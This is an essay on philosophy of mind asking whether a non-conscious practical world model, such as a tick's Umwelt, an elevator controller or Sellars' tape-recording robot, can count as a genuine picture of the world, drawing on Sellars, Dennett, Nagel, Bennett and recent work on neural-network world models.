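# Whether a non-conscious practical world model can count as a genuine picture of the world

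## Sellars' two images and what the question asks

A world model is an inner structure that a system uses to predict its surroundings or guide its actions in them. A rat finding its way through a maze relies on one, and so does a robot vacuum that stores a floor plan. Many world models are practical, meaning that evolution, learning or training shaped them for success in action or prediction rather than for truth as such. Many also operate without anyone being aware of them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model can be a genuine picture of the world, in the sense of a true representation of how things are, or whether it only serves action.

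The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) supplied much of the vocabulary for this dispute. He contrasted the manifest image, the refined common-sense conception of the world, with the scientific image, the conception that theoretical science builds. Both are human conceptions, but Daniel Dennett later extended the manifest image to every organism, including those with no awareness of it. Szubka (2019), in *Wilfrid Sellars and the Two Images of the World*, regards this extension as a misinterpretation of Sellars.

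### From the original image to the manifest image

Sellars presented the two images in a pair of public lectures at the University of Pittsburgh in December 1960 and published them as *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962). He deliberately used the ambiguity of the word "image". An image can be a projection, such as a tree's shadow on a wall, which exists as much as the tree does but depends on it. It can also be something imagined, which may or may not exist, such as a person dancing in the next room. Sellars used the word mostly as a metaphor for a conception, and he did not mean to deny the reality of what he called an image. He also warned that both images are idealizations, roughly like frictionless bodies in physics.

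The manifest image was preceded by what Sellars called the original image, in which every object is a person. Being a tree was one way of being a person, much as being a triangle is one way of being a plane figure, so early humans did not see a tree and then hold the additional, superstitious belief that it was a person. In this image, if the wind blew down a house, either it had decided to do so, and someone might have talked it out of it, or it had acted from habit or on impulse.

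The manifest image developed as people gradually pruned this picture. At an intermediate stage they no longer thought of the wind as deliberating, but still thought of it as having habits and impulses, so nature was full of what Sellars called "truncated persons". Eventually people could say "the wind blew the house down" without implying that the wind knew what it was doing. Sellars named persons as the primary objects of the manifest image, even though it also contains animals, rivers and stones, because people arrived at their idea of a mere thing by subtracting from the idea of a person.

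Sellars held that, on this ordering, only a being capable of deliberation can properly be said to act, even from habit. An earthworm that learns to turn right in a T-shaped maze therefore has a "habit" only in a metaphorical sense. Sellars thought the metaphor was harmless unless someone assumed that the earthworm's habits were the same sort of thing as a person's.

The manifest image includes a great deal of careful, critical, quantitative knowledge, so it is not naive. Besides the change in categories just described, it has undergone what Sellars called empirical refinement. People observe which perceptible things go together, apply rules of induction and statistics, and add to or subtract from their beliefs accordingly. For example, people can discover that litmus paper turns red in acid without a theory of matter, because they can see the paper, the acid and the redness.

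### What postulation adds

Sellars stipulated that the manifest image excludes postulating imperceptible things to explain how perceptible things behave. Common sense therefore includes the correlation between acid and litmus paper turning red, but not the theory that relates the paper's absorption and emission of light to its chemical composition. He conceded that correlation and postulation have always worked together in practice, since scientists often use theories to decide which correlations to look for. A science of pure correlation is therefore a fiction, though he thought it a useful one. He remarked that "postulational" or "theoretical" image might have been a better name for the scientific image.

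Postulation separates the scientific image from the manifest image because it changes the list of what exists. Induction over perceptible things yields better generalizations about objects that people already recognize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, postulation introduces new kinds of basic object, such as subatomic particles and fields, and begins a framework that could describe and explain everything without mentioning the old objects. This framework is unfinished. The physicist describes a human being as a swirl of particles and fields, the biochemist and the physiologist each describe something different, and "the" scientific image is what would result from combining all these partial images.

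Scientists build all these theories on observations of ordinary tables, dials and litmus papers, so the scientific image depends on the manifest image for its method. Sellars denied that its truth also depends on the manifest image. If the scientific image could be the whole truth about what there is, then it is a rival to the manifest image, and the two cannot both be accepted unchanged.

Sellars considered three accounts of how manifest objects relate to systems of particles. Manifest objects may be systems of particles, as a forest is a number of trees. Or manifest objects may be what really exists, and talk of particles a "symbolic tool", like the measuring wheels people roll across maps, which help a traveller without describing the terrain. Or manifest objects may be how systems of particles appear to human minds.

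Sellars used the example of a pink ice cube to argue against identifying manifest objects with systems of particles. A ladder can consist of parts that are not ladders, because being a ladder consists in rungs and rails having certain shapes and standing in certain relations. Pinkness seems different, because the cube looks pink throughout, with every region pink however small, and it seems that no arrangement of colourless particles could have that property. The argument assumes that every property of a system consists in the properties and relations of its parts, a principle Sellars admitted he was not defending. Dorato (2023) is unpersuaded, arguing in *On Sellars' Attempt to Build a Synoptic Image of the World* that physics can explain a table's colour by the physical properties of its surface, and that the two descriptions may pick out the same thing in different ways.

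Sellars also rejected the symbolic-tool view and concluded that manifest objects are appearances. He wrote that, from the scientific point of view, the manifest image is an "'inadequate' but pragmatically useful likeness" of a reality that only the scientific image could, in principle, represent adequately.

### Useful without being true

With this verdict, Sellars was challenging the everyday framework as a whole, not people's judgements within it about the colours of their furniture. Within that framework, it is absurd to deny that a visible chair has a colour. Sellars held that the framework is adequate for everyday purposes but not acceptable as an account of what there is, all things considered. The reply "but we know that there are pink ice cubes" cannot support the framework because it is made from within it.

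A better defence appeals to practical success. People find their way around by thinking in terms of coloured objects in space and time, and it would be odd if they managed this with a framework that misrepresented things. Sellars granted that the argument has force, but he answered that the scientific image can explain the success in its own terms, by showing that manifest objects and their scientific counterparts are similar enough in structure. He added that even an inconsistent framework can work well from case to case, as some mathematical theories have done despite containing contradictions that never appeared in routine use.

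On Sellars' view, even the manifest image, which people have criticized and corrected for millennia, can be useful without being true. So the fact that a frog catches flies or a robot avoids the sofa does not alone show that its model represents the world truly. But it would be unreasonable to require the frog's or robot's model to meet the standards of finished science. If a genuine picture had to meet them, everyday human thought would fail too, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Sellars also calls the manifest image a "likeness" of reality, and on his account it works because it shares structure with what is really there, which is more than mere usefulness.

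Sellars also restricted the verdict in another way. In his earlier *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he declared that "science is the measure of all things", but only in the dimension of describing and explaining. People also use concepts to express intentions. To think of someone as a person is partly to think of them as a fellow member of a community with shared intentions, and a thought of the form "we shall do this in such circumstances" rehearses an intention rather than classifying or explaining anything. Sellars wanted to join this language of intentions to the scientific image, not translate it into scientific terms. In *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, deVries argues that the two images must then share that language, which complicates the claim that the scientific image has priority but does not give priority to the manifest image.

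### Two things that "aware" can mean

To call a model non-conscious is to say that awareness is missing, and the word covers at least two different things.

One is phenomenal consciousness. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, defined the phenomenally conscious aspect of a state as what it is like to be in that state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* uses the example of hearing a violin. There is something it is like to hear one, and that quality is absent when a person merely thinks about how lovely violins are.

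The other is conceptual awareness, which is grasping something as being of a kind, in a way that can figure in reasons. Sellars explained this using the report "This is green". Suppose someone has acquired a reliable tendency to say this when looking at a green thing in standard conditions. That isn't enough for knowledge, since a thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings. Sellars argued that the speaker must also know that such reports are reliable signs of green things in those conditions, and so be able to treat the report as a reason to believe something green is there. To credit someone with knowledge is to place them in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say. He concluded that all awareness of sorts and facts is "a linguistic affair".

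Sensing and classifying are therefore distinct on this view. A creature might have vivid sensations of green without being aware, in the conceptual sense, that anything is green. Sellars thought the two pose separate problems for science. People conceive of thoughts by their role, as they conceive of a chess move reported by telegraph without knowing what the distant pieces look like, so a brain process could in principle fill that role. They conceive of sensations by their quality, so the problem of the pink ice cube arises again.

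Conceptual awareness is easily confused with access-consciousness, which Block contrasted with phenomenal consciousness. On Block's definition, which Stoljar quotes in full in *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. This definition concerns where information is available. Sellars' requirement is stricter because it calls for a subject who can measure thoughts by standards of correctness and evidence. He thought this ability arrived in a single jump, which he called "the coming into being of man". Dorato objects that such a jump fits badly with a gradual evolution of cognitive capacities and needs more empirical support than Sellars gave it.

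### Representation, accuracy and world models

A representation is a state or structure that stands for something other than itself and presents it as being a certain way. Its accuracy condition is the way the world must be for the representation to be correct. A weather map with a rain symbol over Lisbon stands for Lisbon and presents it as rainy; its accuracy condition is that it is raining in Lisbon. The map has this condition whether or not the condition holds, and it keeps it when the sun is out. (Some philosophers would stop the discussion here. Bas van Fraassen, as Szubka reports, rejects the idea that everyday practice and science give people images of the world in the first place.)

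*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that "world model" has no settled definition. In artificial intelligence, it usually means an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that such a model needs to reproduce only the aspects of the world that suffice for useful prediction and control.

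A more exact proposal comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, who set aside the effects of action and ask only whether a network represents the current state of its world. Take a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Let $w$ be the actual state of the living room, $\alpha$ the camera's conversion of that state into an image, and $f_1$ the first part of the network's computation, which turns the image into internal activity. Let $\varphi$ be the function that takes the real room to a simple floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The network contains the floor plan as a world model if there is a read-out function $g$ such that

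$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

Reading the plan off the network's internal activity gives the same result as drawing it from the room. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ have to be simple functions, because if they could be arbitrarily complex, almost any activity would count as a model of something.

Under this definition, good performance does not establish that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The definition also makes no reference to truth, awareness or purpose. It specifies when an inner structure corresponds to the world, but leaves open whether that correspondence makes the structure a picture.

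### The argument against non-conscious pictures

Someone who thinks a non-conscious practical world model does not count as a genuine picture of the world can argue that a genuine picture must meet five requirements.

1. It must match what it is a picture of. Some relation has to hold between the picture and its object, such as the relation between the distances on a map and the distances on the ground. Sellars' own notion of picturing, a causal, map-like match that needs no awareness, is one account of it.
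2. It must be able to be wrong. A tree's shadow depends on the tree but cannot be mistaken about it. A picture has an accuracy condition, and the world may fail to meet it.
3. It must describe how things are and not merely direct what to do. "It is raining" describes; "take an umbrella" directs, and nobody can call the instruction true or false, however good it is.
4. It must owe its success to being true. A navigator who assumes that the stars wheel around a motionless Earth can reach port safely, and the assumption that the Earth stands still is not true.
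5. It must belong to a subject who is aware, in one of the two senses: a subject for whom there is something it is like to be in some state, or a subject who can grasp things as being of a kind and give reasons.

The remaining premise is that a non-conscious practical model always fails at least one of these. It follows that no such model is a genuine picture of the world, however well it works.

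The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. An opponent can accept the requirement of matching, error, description or success and try to produce a non-conscious model that meets it. But a simple robot with no awareness fails the requirement of an aware subject by definition, so the opponent can only deny that pictures need such a subject. People are a harder case, because someone can be aware of a great deal and still act on a model they are never aware of. Whether that model meets the requirement depends on whether the person must be aware of what it represents or only be the kind of being that is aware of something.

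## Dennett's claim that every organism has a manifest image

Anyone who wants to resist that argument needs examples of non-conscious models that might count as pictures. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) offered an example for every species. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he began by observing that every organism responds to whatever bears on its survival and ignores the rest. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he wrote of each species' manifest image. Thomas Nagel, reviewing that book in The New York Review of Books (2017), noted that Dennett had extended Sellars' idea to all living things, "all the way down to bacteria".

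Dennett arrived at this view by taking over a biologist's account of animal worlds and dropping the subject from it.

### The tick's Umwelt

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the term Umwelt for the part of the surroundings that an organism can detect and respond to. His *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (2010), the English translation of a book he published in 1934, begins with the tick. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig, using her light-sensitive skin to find the way because she has no eyes. She hangs there until a mammal passes, which may take a very long time. The Zoological Institute in Rostock kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years.

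Three cues then control the tick's behavior. The skin glands of all mammals give off butyric acid, and when the smell reaches the tick, she lets go and falls. If she lands on hair, the contact ends her response to the smell and sets her running about. When she reaches a warm, bare patch of skin, the warmth ends the running, and she bores in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed the mammal, and she climbs back up.

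Experiments showed how little else the tick registers. When ticks were offered liquids other than blood behind artificial membranes, they bored through and drank any liquid that was at the right temperature. A mammal's body gives off hundreds of effects, but only three of them play any part in the tick's Umwelt. Von Uexküll called this world impoverished but thought its poverty was useful because it made the tick's actions certain, and "certainty is more important than riches".

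Dennett added to this the idea of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer a particular creature. *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* (Dennett, 2015) describes an animal's Umwelt as consisting first of all of things to eat or mate with, openings to walk through, holes to hide in and things to stand on. Affordances are relative to the creature, so a gap under a shed is a hiding place for a mouse but not for a horse. But it is a fact that the mouse fits in the gap, so a model that sorts the world into affordances can be centred on the creature without being false.

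Philosophers use "ontology" for an account of what exists, but Dennett used it more narrowly, for the things that matter to an organism and that it therefore has to tell apart and anticipate. In a passage of *Intuition Pumps* that Szubka quotes, he called this kind of ontology "narcissistic" because it contains only what matters most to its owner. He added that an Umwelt is "not necessarily inner or subjective in the sense of being conscious".

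Von Uexküll would have objected. He wrote his book against people who thought of animals as machines, and he insisted that the tick is a subject, comparable to a machine's operator and never to the machine. He argued that a bell's clapper does its job only if someone swings it, and reacts to heat, acid or an electric current as any other piece of metal would, whereas a muscle reacts to all of these by contracting. He concluded that every living cell translates outside influences into a sign of its own and must therefore perceive.

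Responding in the same way to different things does not show that an animal perceives them. Some smoke alarms make the same sound for smoke, steam and dust, and nobody thinks they perceive anything. Von Uexküll's better question was why the tick responds to a mammal's butyric acid, hair and warmth and to nothing else about it. He thought that only the connection between a living subject and its object could explain this. Dennett could explain it by natural selection instead. Ticks that responded to these three cues found blood and left descendants, and ticks that responded to other things mostly did not. If that is enough to explain the choice of cues, Dennett can keep von Uexküll's description of the tick's world without assuming that there is a subject.

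### An ontology for an elevator

Dennett used automated elevators as his example of an ontology that nobody is aware of. He called the Umwelt an "engineering" concept and compared it to the ontology of a bank of elevators in a skyscraper, meaning all the kinds of things and situations the elevators have to distinguish and deal with.

The elevator controller has to keep track of the floors and of each car's position and direction. It has to distinguish a call from a landing, which comes with a direction, from a request made inside a car. It also has to register whether the doors are open, shut or blocked, and whether the load is over the limit. It combines these into more complicated situations. For example, a car going up past the twelfth floor can collect a passenger there who wants to go up, but should leave one who wants to go down, and a full car should not stop for either. The controller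 does not have to distinguish a surgeon from a burglar, or a person from a crate of the same weight.

Dennett described an "elevator ontology" as the ontology that theorists need to posit to account for a system's dispositions and talents. Theorists write this list, but the elevator's behavior constrains what they can put on it. Someone who leaves out the difference between calls to go up and calls to go down will predict the wrong stops. The list therefore belongs to the elevator, and not just to the engineer who wrote it, in the sense that there is a fact about which distinctions the elevator makes. This is so even though no part of the elevator understands what a floor is or could give the height of the building as a reason for anything.

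We learn less from the list about what is inside the elevator. In earlier work, Dennett described an automatic elevator that could switch between one program for workdays and another for nights and weekends. The workday program makes the elevator behave in a way that suits a workday, but the elevator need not contain any symbol that stands for workdays. An ontology in Dennett's sense can therefore include things that no separate inner structure represents. If a picture must match its object, a list of everything the elevator distinguishes is not enough to show that it has a picture of the building, because the engineer must still show that something inside it is arranged like the building.

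Dennett thought that people's relation to their world differs from the elevator's, and his example was the cuteness of babies. A person might have a detector for babies' facial proportions that triggers an urge to nurture them, all without the person noticing. Cuteness would then belong only to the person's elevator ontology. But people also expect to feel this urge when they look into a crib, and when it comes, they take it as confirmation that the baby is cute. They can point cuteness out, talk about it and cite it when explaining what they did. Dennett supposed that the Umwelt of a starfish, a worm or a daisy is closer to the elevator's ontology than to the human manifest image, and he thought that these expectations about oneself make up much of the difference.

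Dennett called what the elevator and the starfish have "competence without comprehension". One of his favourite examples was the Australian cathedral termite. Shannon Fischer explains in her Tufts Now profile of Dennett that these termites build elaborate structures that regulate the temperature and gases in their colonies, although no termite knows this and there is, in Dennett's words, "no architect termite". The mound has its shape because colonies that built other shapes did worse, but the termites don't build it for that reason. Dennett called such reasons free-floating. Nagel observes in his review that much of human life depends on them too, since people digest meals, grip doorknobs and turn sound waves into meaningful sentences without knowing how they do it or why their bodies do it that way.

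A system can also pick out features as specific as a red cross without comprehension. Dennett imagined an armed drone with a safety device that scans thirty video frames a second for red crosses, so that the drone will not fire on ambulances. The drone works on streams of digits and does not need a screen to display the red to itself. Dennett deliberately called its results "judgments", the word he also used for what the brain does with patterns of nerve impulses. Sellars, who allowed an earthworm habits only in a metaphorical sense, would have wanted a different word. But the drone does at least seem to carry information about what is in front of it, in a form that is not itself red.

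### Patterns in the data

Even if an organism with no comprehension distinguishes between things, those things might be useful inventions. Dennett called the manifest image of each species "a user-illusion brilliantly designed by evolution to fit the needs of its users". He also held, in apparent conflict with this, that the things in it are real patterns rather than mere fictions.

Dennett took the idea of a user-illusion from computers. A person can drop a file into a small tan folder on a screen, though nothing inside the machine is small, tan or shaped like a folder. The screen's designers hid the machine's complicated workings and gave the user something easy to see and handle. Dennett thought that evolution had done the same for organisms, but without a designer who understood the machinery.

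The idea of a real pattern comes from information theory. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used striped images with different amounts of noise. An image with ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a short rule can reproduce the whole image, and we can suppose that the rule takes 100 bits to state.

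If nine dots chosen at random change colour, the stripes are no longer perfect, but the sender can still state the rule and list the exceptions. Specifying one of 900 positions takes ten bits, because $2^{10} = 1024$. The nine exceptions therefore take 90 bits, and the whole message takes 190 bits instead of 900.

If ninety dots are wrong, this method fails, because the list of exceptions alone takes 900 bits. But there is a better method. The sender can number all the possible sets of ninety dots and send the number of the right set, which takes only

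$$\log_2 \binom{900}{90} \approx 418 \text{ bits.}$$

The message takes about 530 bits, including the rule and a few bits for the number of exceptions. When half of the dots are wrong, the stripes are lost in the noise and even this method saves no bits.

The same thing happens with real image files. The website Geometry Matters reproduces six checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse, each noisier than the last. Each takes up 65 KB uncompressed. After compression, the cleanest takes up 1 KB, the next four take up 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, and the noisiest still takes up 65 KB.

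On Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than copying it out bit by bit, whether or not anyone can devise that description. The qualification matters because someone who knew only the first method would wrongly conclude that the image with ninety wrong dots had no pattern worth describing. Other philosophers have since tried to make the criterion more exact. Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive their version from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one string of symbols when given another.

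A pattern that allows compression also allows prediction. Someone who has noticed the stripes in the image with ninety wrong dots can guess the colour of the next dot and be right about nine times in ten. Dennett proposed a test of whether a pattern is real, "can you make money betting on it?", when the physicist Sean Carroll (2020) asked him about this in *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image*. He illustrated the power of everyday patterns with a Martian who knows the position and motion of every particle. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. She and the Martian both predict that two people will come through the door within half an hour, one of them carrying a bottle. She only has to understand a few sentences to predict this, while the Martian has to follow every photon on the route, including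 those at the traffic lights and in the wine shop.

The criterion does not require whoever uses the pattern to be aware of it, so a device that bets on stripes does as well as a person who sees them. In the same interview, Dennett said that natural selection designed organisms to be ruthless finders of patterns, which ignore nearly all the information that reaches them. The tick fits this description well, since its cues of butyric acid, hair and warmth are good signs of blood.

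### Whether an image can be both real and illusory

David Lindeman, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that Dennett's two claims conflict. For most of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett seems to be a realist about the patterns that organisms detect. But when he discusses consciousness, he calls the things in the human manifest image user-illusions, including selves and everything they experience. Lindeman also finds the computer metaphor unhelpful, because on Dennett's view the screen and the user are illusions too.

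For ordinary objects, the conflict is not serious.

The folder on the screen shows why. Files that a user puts into it stay together, open together and disappear together when the user deletes it. Anyone could win money by betting on these regularities. The folder is a good guide to what will happen, but it misleads about what the machine is made of by suggesting that somewhere inside is a compact object containing files. Dennett's motto in the interview with Carroll, that a thing is real, "but it's not what you think it is", fits this reading.

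He gave an example from colour vision. People who see two things of the same shade of green tend to assume that the things are alike underneath, but they may reflect quite different mixtures of light and look the same only because of how human eyes work. In such cases the sameness is a real pattern in how the things affect people, though the assumption is false. A recent paper, *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, supports the same combination from cognitive science. It holds that people learn and update their internal models by extracting real patterns from sensory data, so the mind can construct the everyday world out of patterns that really are there.

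Reconciling the claims this way implies that the notion of a real pattern describes simple organisms' images, if they have any, better than Dennett's notion of a user-illusion for each species does. An illusion of this kind requires someone who takes the pattern for something else. The elevator's controller keeps track of floors but has no view about what they are made of, so it cannot be under an illusion about that. The same presumably goes for the tick and butyric acid. Both models leave out nearly everything, but that does not make them wrong about what they leave out.

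Lindeman's worry is harder to answer when the supposed illusion is consciousness itself. Tye (2018), in *The Grand Illusion*, agrees with Dennett that a person can represent red stripes when there are no red stripes on the screen, on the retina or in the brain. But an illusion occurs when things appear other than they are, and Tye asks to whom anything could appear if consciousness were an illusion too. He accepts both the representations and the experience, and explains the experience by the role some representations play in the brain. Dennett's case for non-conscious images can survive this objection because it relies on the claim that organisms detect real patterns, which someone can accept while rejecting everything Dennett said about human experience.

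### Whether it is still an image

Nagel objects that Dennett uses the word "image" in a way that removes its meaning. Dennett held that the red stripes a person seems to see in an afterimage of the American flag exist only in the sense in which Santa Claus exists for a child who believes in him. Nagel takes this to mean that the experience is just a belief, revealed by what the person is inclined to say. He recalls that bacteria and trees have manifest images only in the sense that their behaviour reveals them. If the same is true of people, he concludes, "the manifest image is not an image after all".

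Nagel mainly objects that the account leaves out subjective experience, which he considers glaringly obvious. A reader who does not share his view of experience can still find some merit in the objection. If an organism's image consists only of its behaviour, there is nothing to compare with the world. A program that plays tic-tac-toe from a table of moves behaves exactly like one that keeps track of the board, but only the second contains anything that resembles a board. By this standard, Dennett's list of what an organism distinguishes describes its abilities, and the list could be the same whether or not the organism had a picture inside it.

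Dennett's reply for humans was that the brain really does represent the things that matter to the behaviour it controls. He thought it does this through layered predictions, such as that a solid object has a back that will come into view as one walks around it. Investigators can test this claim about what goes on inside people. They would have to look for such a structure in a bacterium or a tree too, and might not find one. So Nagel's objection counts against the claim that *every* organism has a manifest image, but many non-conscious organisms could still have one.

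Jonathan Bennett had raised a different difficulty years earlier, about what Dennett called the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett applied this even to thermostats, so one could say that a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would warm it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed that such talk is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common, a requirement he called the unity condition.

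Bennett asks us to imagine an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, and talk of what the animal wants or thinks adds nothing to that description. A predator, by contrast, may get food by running, swimming, climbing or killing, and may respond now to a smell and now to a sound. These episodes share no single stimulus or movement, but in each one the animal could do something to get food, or was in a situation resembling one where it could, and it did what was likely to bring it food. Someone who sees this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, which they could not predict from a list of reflexes.

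The thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does, not because it is an artefact. Bennett thought that talk of beliefs and wants can be more or less justified, and that for some things it isn't justified at all. The tick seems to fail too. Its three steps are three links between a stimulus and a movement, much like those in the animal with the tentacles, and von Uexküll himself granted that they were reflexes. A bank of elevators does slightly better, since the controller may answer the same call with different cars and movements depending on what else is going on, but a single program still accounts for everything it does.

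Bennett's condition is about beliefs and wants, and Dennett's claim about Umwelten requires neither. The tick can detect butyric acid without believing anything. But the condition does show how little it takes to have an ontology in Dennett's sense. A thermostat distinguishes rooms that are too cold from rooms that are not, so it has an ontology with two entries. It seems a stretch to call that an image of the world, manifest or otherwise. Bennett's way of drawing the line has the advantage of not mentioning consciousness. It depends on how many different situations the system can classify together, and how many different things it can then do about them.

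### What Dennett kept for people

Szubka also argues that Dennett misinterprets Sellars. For Sellars, the standards by which people measure their thoughts hold for anyone. The manifest image is essentially social because a group has to maintain these standards and mediate between the individual and the world, and a bacterium belongs to no such group. Szubka finds a narrower use of the term in Dennett alongside the wide one. As he reads *Intuition Pumps*, simple organisms use their image without explicit awareness of its content, whereas people and some animals are fully aware of theirs, and only theirs is a manifest image in the exact sense.

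Dennett later applied the idea more narrowly. In *Comment on Schliesser* (2018), a reply to the philosopher Eric Schliesser, he complained that Sellars had largely ignored the steps from the thought of other mammals, through that of primates, to human thought. He asked, without answering, whether chimpanzees and bonobos share something like Sellars' original image, or whether the affordances common to them only prefigure it. The original image is an odd one to attribute to apes, because every object in it is a person, and an ape would need some idea of a person to have it. Dennett seems to have had in mind only that the original image is naive and uncritical.

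Dennett was more definite about the manifest image. He allowed that many animals may minimize prediction errors without knowing it, and that people inherited the same machinery and were just as ignorant of it. But he placed Sellars' manifest image on the human side of any great divide between people and the other great apes, because it is "a world of people who know they are people". People have a huge store of fact and fancy, and they know that they have it. Dennett also said of human affordances that "we share them", meaning that people not only have them in common but can compare notes and reflect on the grounds of their convictions.

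People can compare their pictures of the world and ticks can't, which is a good reason to reserve the term "manifest image" for people, as Sellars did. Two people who both take a crate for a seat can disagree about whether it will hold, and one can talk the other out of sitting on it. Two ticks on the same twig respond to the same three cues, but neither can find out that the other does. The tick may still represent something, because having a picture of the world doesn't require being able to compare it with another's.

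## Sellars' robot: picturing the world without awareness

Dennett's elevators distinguish calls to go up from calls to go down, but that does not show that anything inside them has the same layout as the building. In *Being and Being Known*, a paper he gave to the American Catholic Philosophical Association in April 1960, Sellars imagined a robot that does contain something with the same layout as its surroundings. It records them on tape and steers by the record. He called the relation between the record and the surroundings "picturing". Because picturing is a causal relation, a machine can picture its surroundings without being aware of anything. If Sellars was right, a non-conscious model can match the world in the way a picture has to.

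Many in Sellars' audience would have held, with Thomas Aquinas and his followers, that a mind that knows a thing is in some sense identical with it in form. O'Callaghan (2014) explains in *The Identity of Knower and Known* that Sellars replaced this identity with isomorphism, a notion he borrowed from set theory. Two systems are isomorphic if someone could pair their members so that the relations in one match the relations in the other. The seating plan for a dinner is isomorphic to the dinner if neighbouring names on the plan belong to neighbouring guests. Because he had an unusual view of meaning, Sellars thought that such a match could hold between mind and world apart from any question of meaning or truth.

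### Meaning as a role

Sellars used "signifying" for meaning something, and he denied that it relates words to the world. He thought that someone who says the German word "rot" means red is classifying the word, by saying that it does in German what "red" does in English. On his view, the statement only appears to report a relation between the word and a colour, or all the red things. Similarly, someone explaining an unfamiliar chess set might pick up a lump of wood and say that it is a bishop. This classifies the lump by how it may move, without connecting it to anything outside the game.

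Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, sets out the moves that give a word its role. A person can enter the language by looking at a tomato and saying "that's red", move within it by going from "that's red" to "that's coloured", and leave it by saying "I shall stop at the red light" and then stopping. Rules govern all these moves, but speakers need not have the rules in mind. Sellars distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be, such as the rule that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock can satisfy that rule without knowing any rules. A child can satisfy the rules for "red" in much the same way, because adults praise and correct what the child says.

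This view has the advantage of working for words such as "or", which do not seem to stand for anything. "Oder" means or because Germans reason with it roughly as English speakers reason with "or". How alike the two roles have to be depends on why someone is comparing them. If Germans used "oder" only when both options might hold, and English speakers used "or" only when one option excluded the other, a translator might treat the words as equivalent for some purposes but not others.

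But if meaning is only a matter of roles within a language, something else has to tie the language as a whole to the world. *In Defense of Picturing* (Sachs, 2018) calls this need "cognitive friction". For example, when people stopped classifying whales as fish, they went on responding to the same animals. Requiring consistency cannot provide this friction, because a novel can be consistent even though none of it happened.

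Sellars held that picturing relates physical things, such as marks on a tape or events in a brain, to other physical things around them. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1968) he described it as "a relation between two relational systems" and denied that truth is a relation at all. He added that the pictured objects must help cause the picture, and that pictures, like maps, can be more or less adequate.

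### The robot and its tape

The robot sends out high-frequency radiation, which the objects around it reflect in patterns that depend on where they are. Each pattern causes the robot to print certain marks on its tape, including marks for the place and time. Sellars called these entries the robot's "observations", putting the word in quotation marks as he did with the other psychological words he applied to the robot.

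The robot can play the tape back and scan it. Its wiring takes it from some entries to others according to logic and mathematics, and it prints the results. It also generalizes from experience. Suppose the tape contains several entries for lightning followed by thunder nearby, and none for lightning followed by quiet. The robot then prints the generalization that thunder always follows lightning. The next time it records a flash, it can add thunder to the tape before detecting any. If it later records a flash followed by quiet, its wiring cancels the generalization, and it stops adding thunder on that basis.

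The wiring also includes what Sellars called "resolutions", which link circumstances to actions. A robot might have a resolution to take shelter whenever lightning is nearby. When the tape has an entry for nearby lightning, the robot combines it with the resolution and prints an entry for taking shelter, which starts its motors. So the marks that record the weather also help to move the robot. As the robot wanders, it adjusts better and better to its surroundings and comes to contain what Sellars called "an increasingly adequate and detailed picture of its environment".

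An engineer could describe all this without mentioning sensations or anyone's understanding of what the marks are about. Suppose the robot prints a pair of colons, "::", whenever its sensors register lightning. The mark pictures lightning because of how the wiring connects such marks to flashes and to other marks. Whether it also signifies lightning depends on how closely its role on the tape resembles the role of the word "lightning" in English. According to Akagi, Sellars thought people would be tempted to say that the mark signifies lightning only because they had already recognized that it pictures lightning. So signifying depends on picturing, but a mark can picture something without signifying anything.

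The generalization about thunder seems to contribute to the picture differently from the individual entries. It does not correspond to any particular flash or rumble, but it leads the robot to print entries about thunder at particular places and times, including thunder its sensors never registered. This extends the picture beyond what the robot has detected. A false generalization would lead the robot to print entries about thunder that never happened, although the cancelling mechanism limits these errors.

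Sachs holds that the robot needs only to detect features of its environment, change its own state in response and behave differently because of the change, but this is not enough for a picture. A thermostat does all three when a metal strip bends in the cold and switches on the heating, yet the strip has no parts that correspond to the parts of the room. The robot has many marks, and the relations among them correspond to relations among the things they stand for.

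Sellars returned to this idea nearly two decades later with the example of a missile that uses an inner map to adjust its course. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation*, divides such a system into the map and a part that combines sections of the map with the system's goals to produce a movement. The same map could therefore serve a missile with a different target, or one whose goal was to avoid the original target. This division helps explain how states that Sellars describes in seemingly static terms can be connected with action, a puzzle that Koons and Sachs (2022) raise in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*.

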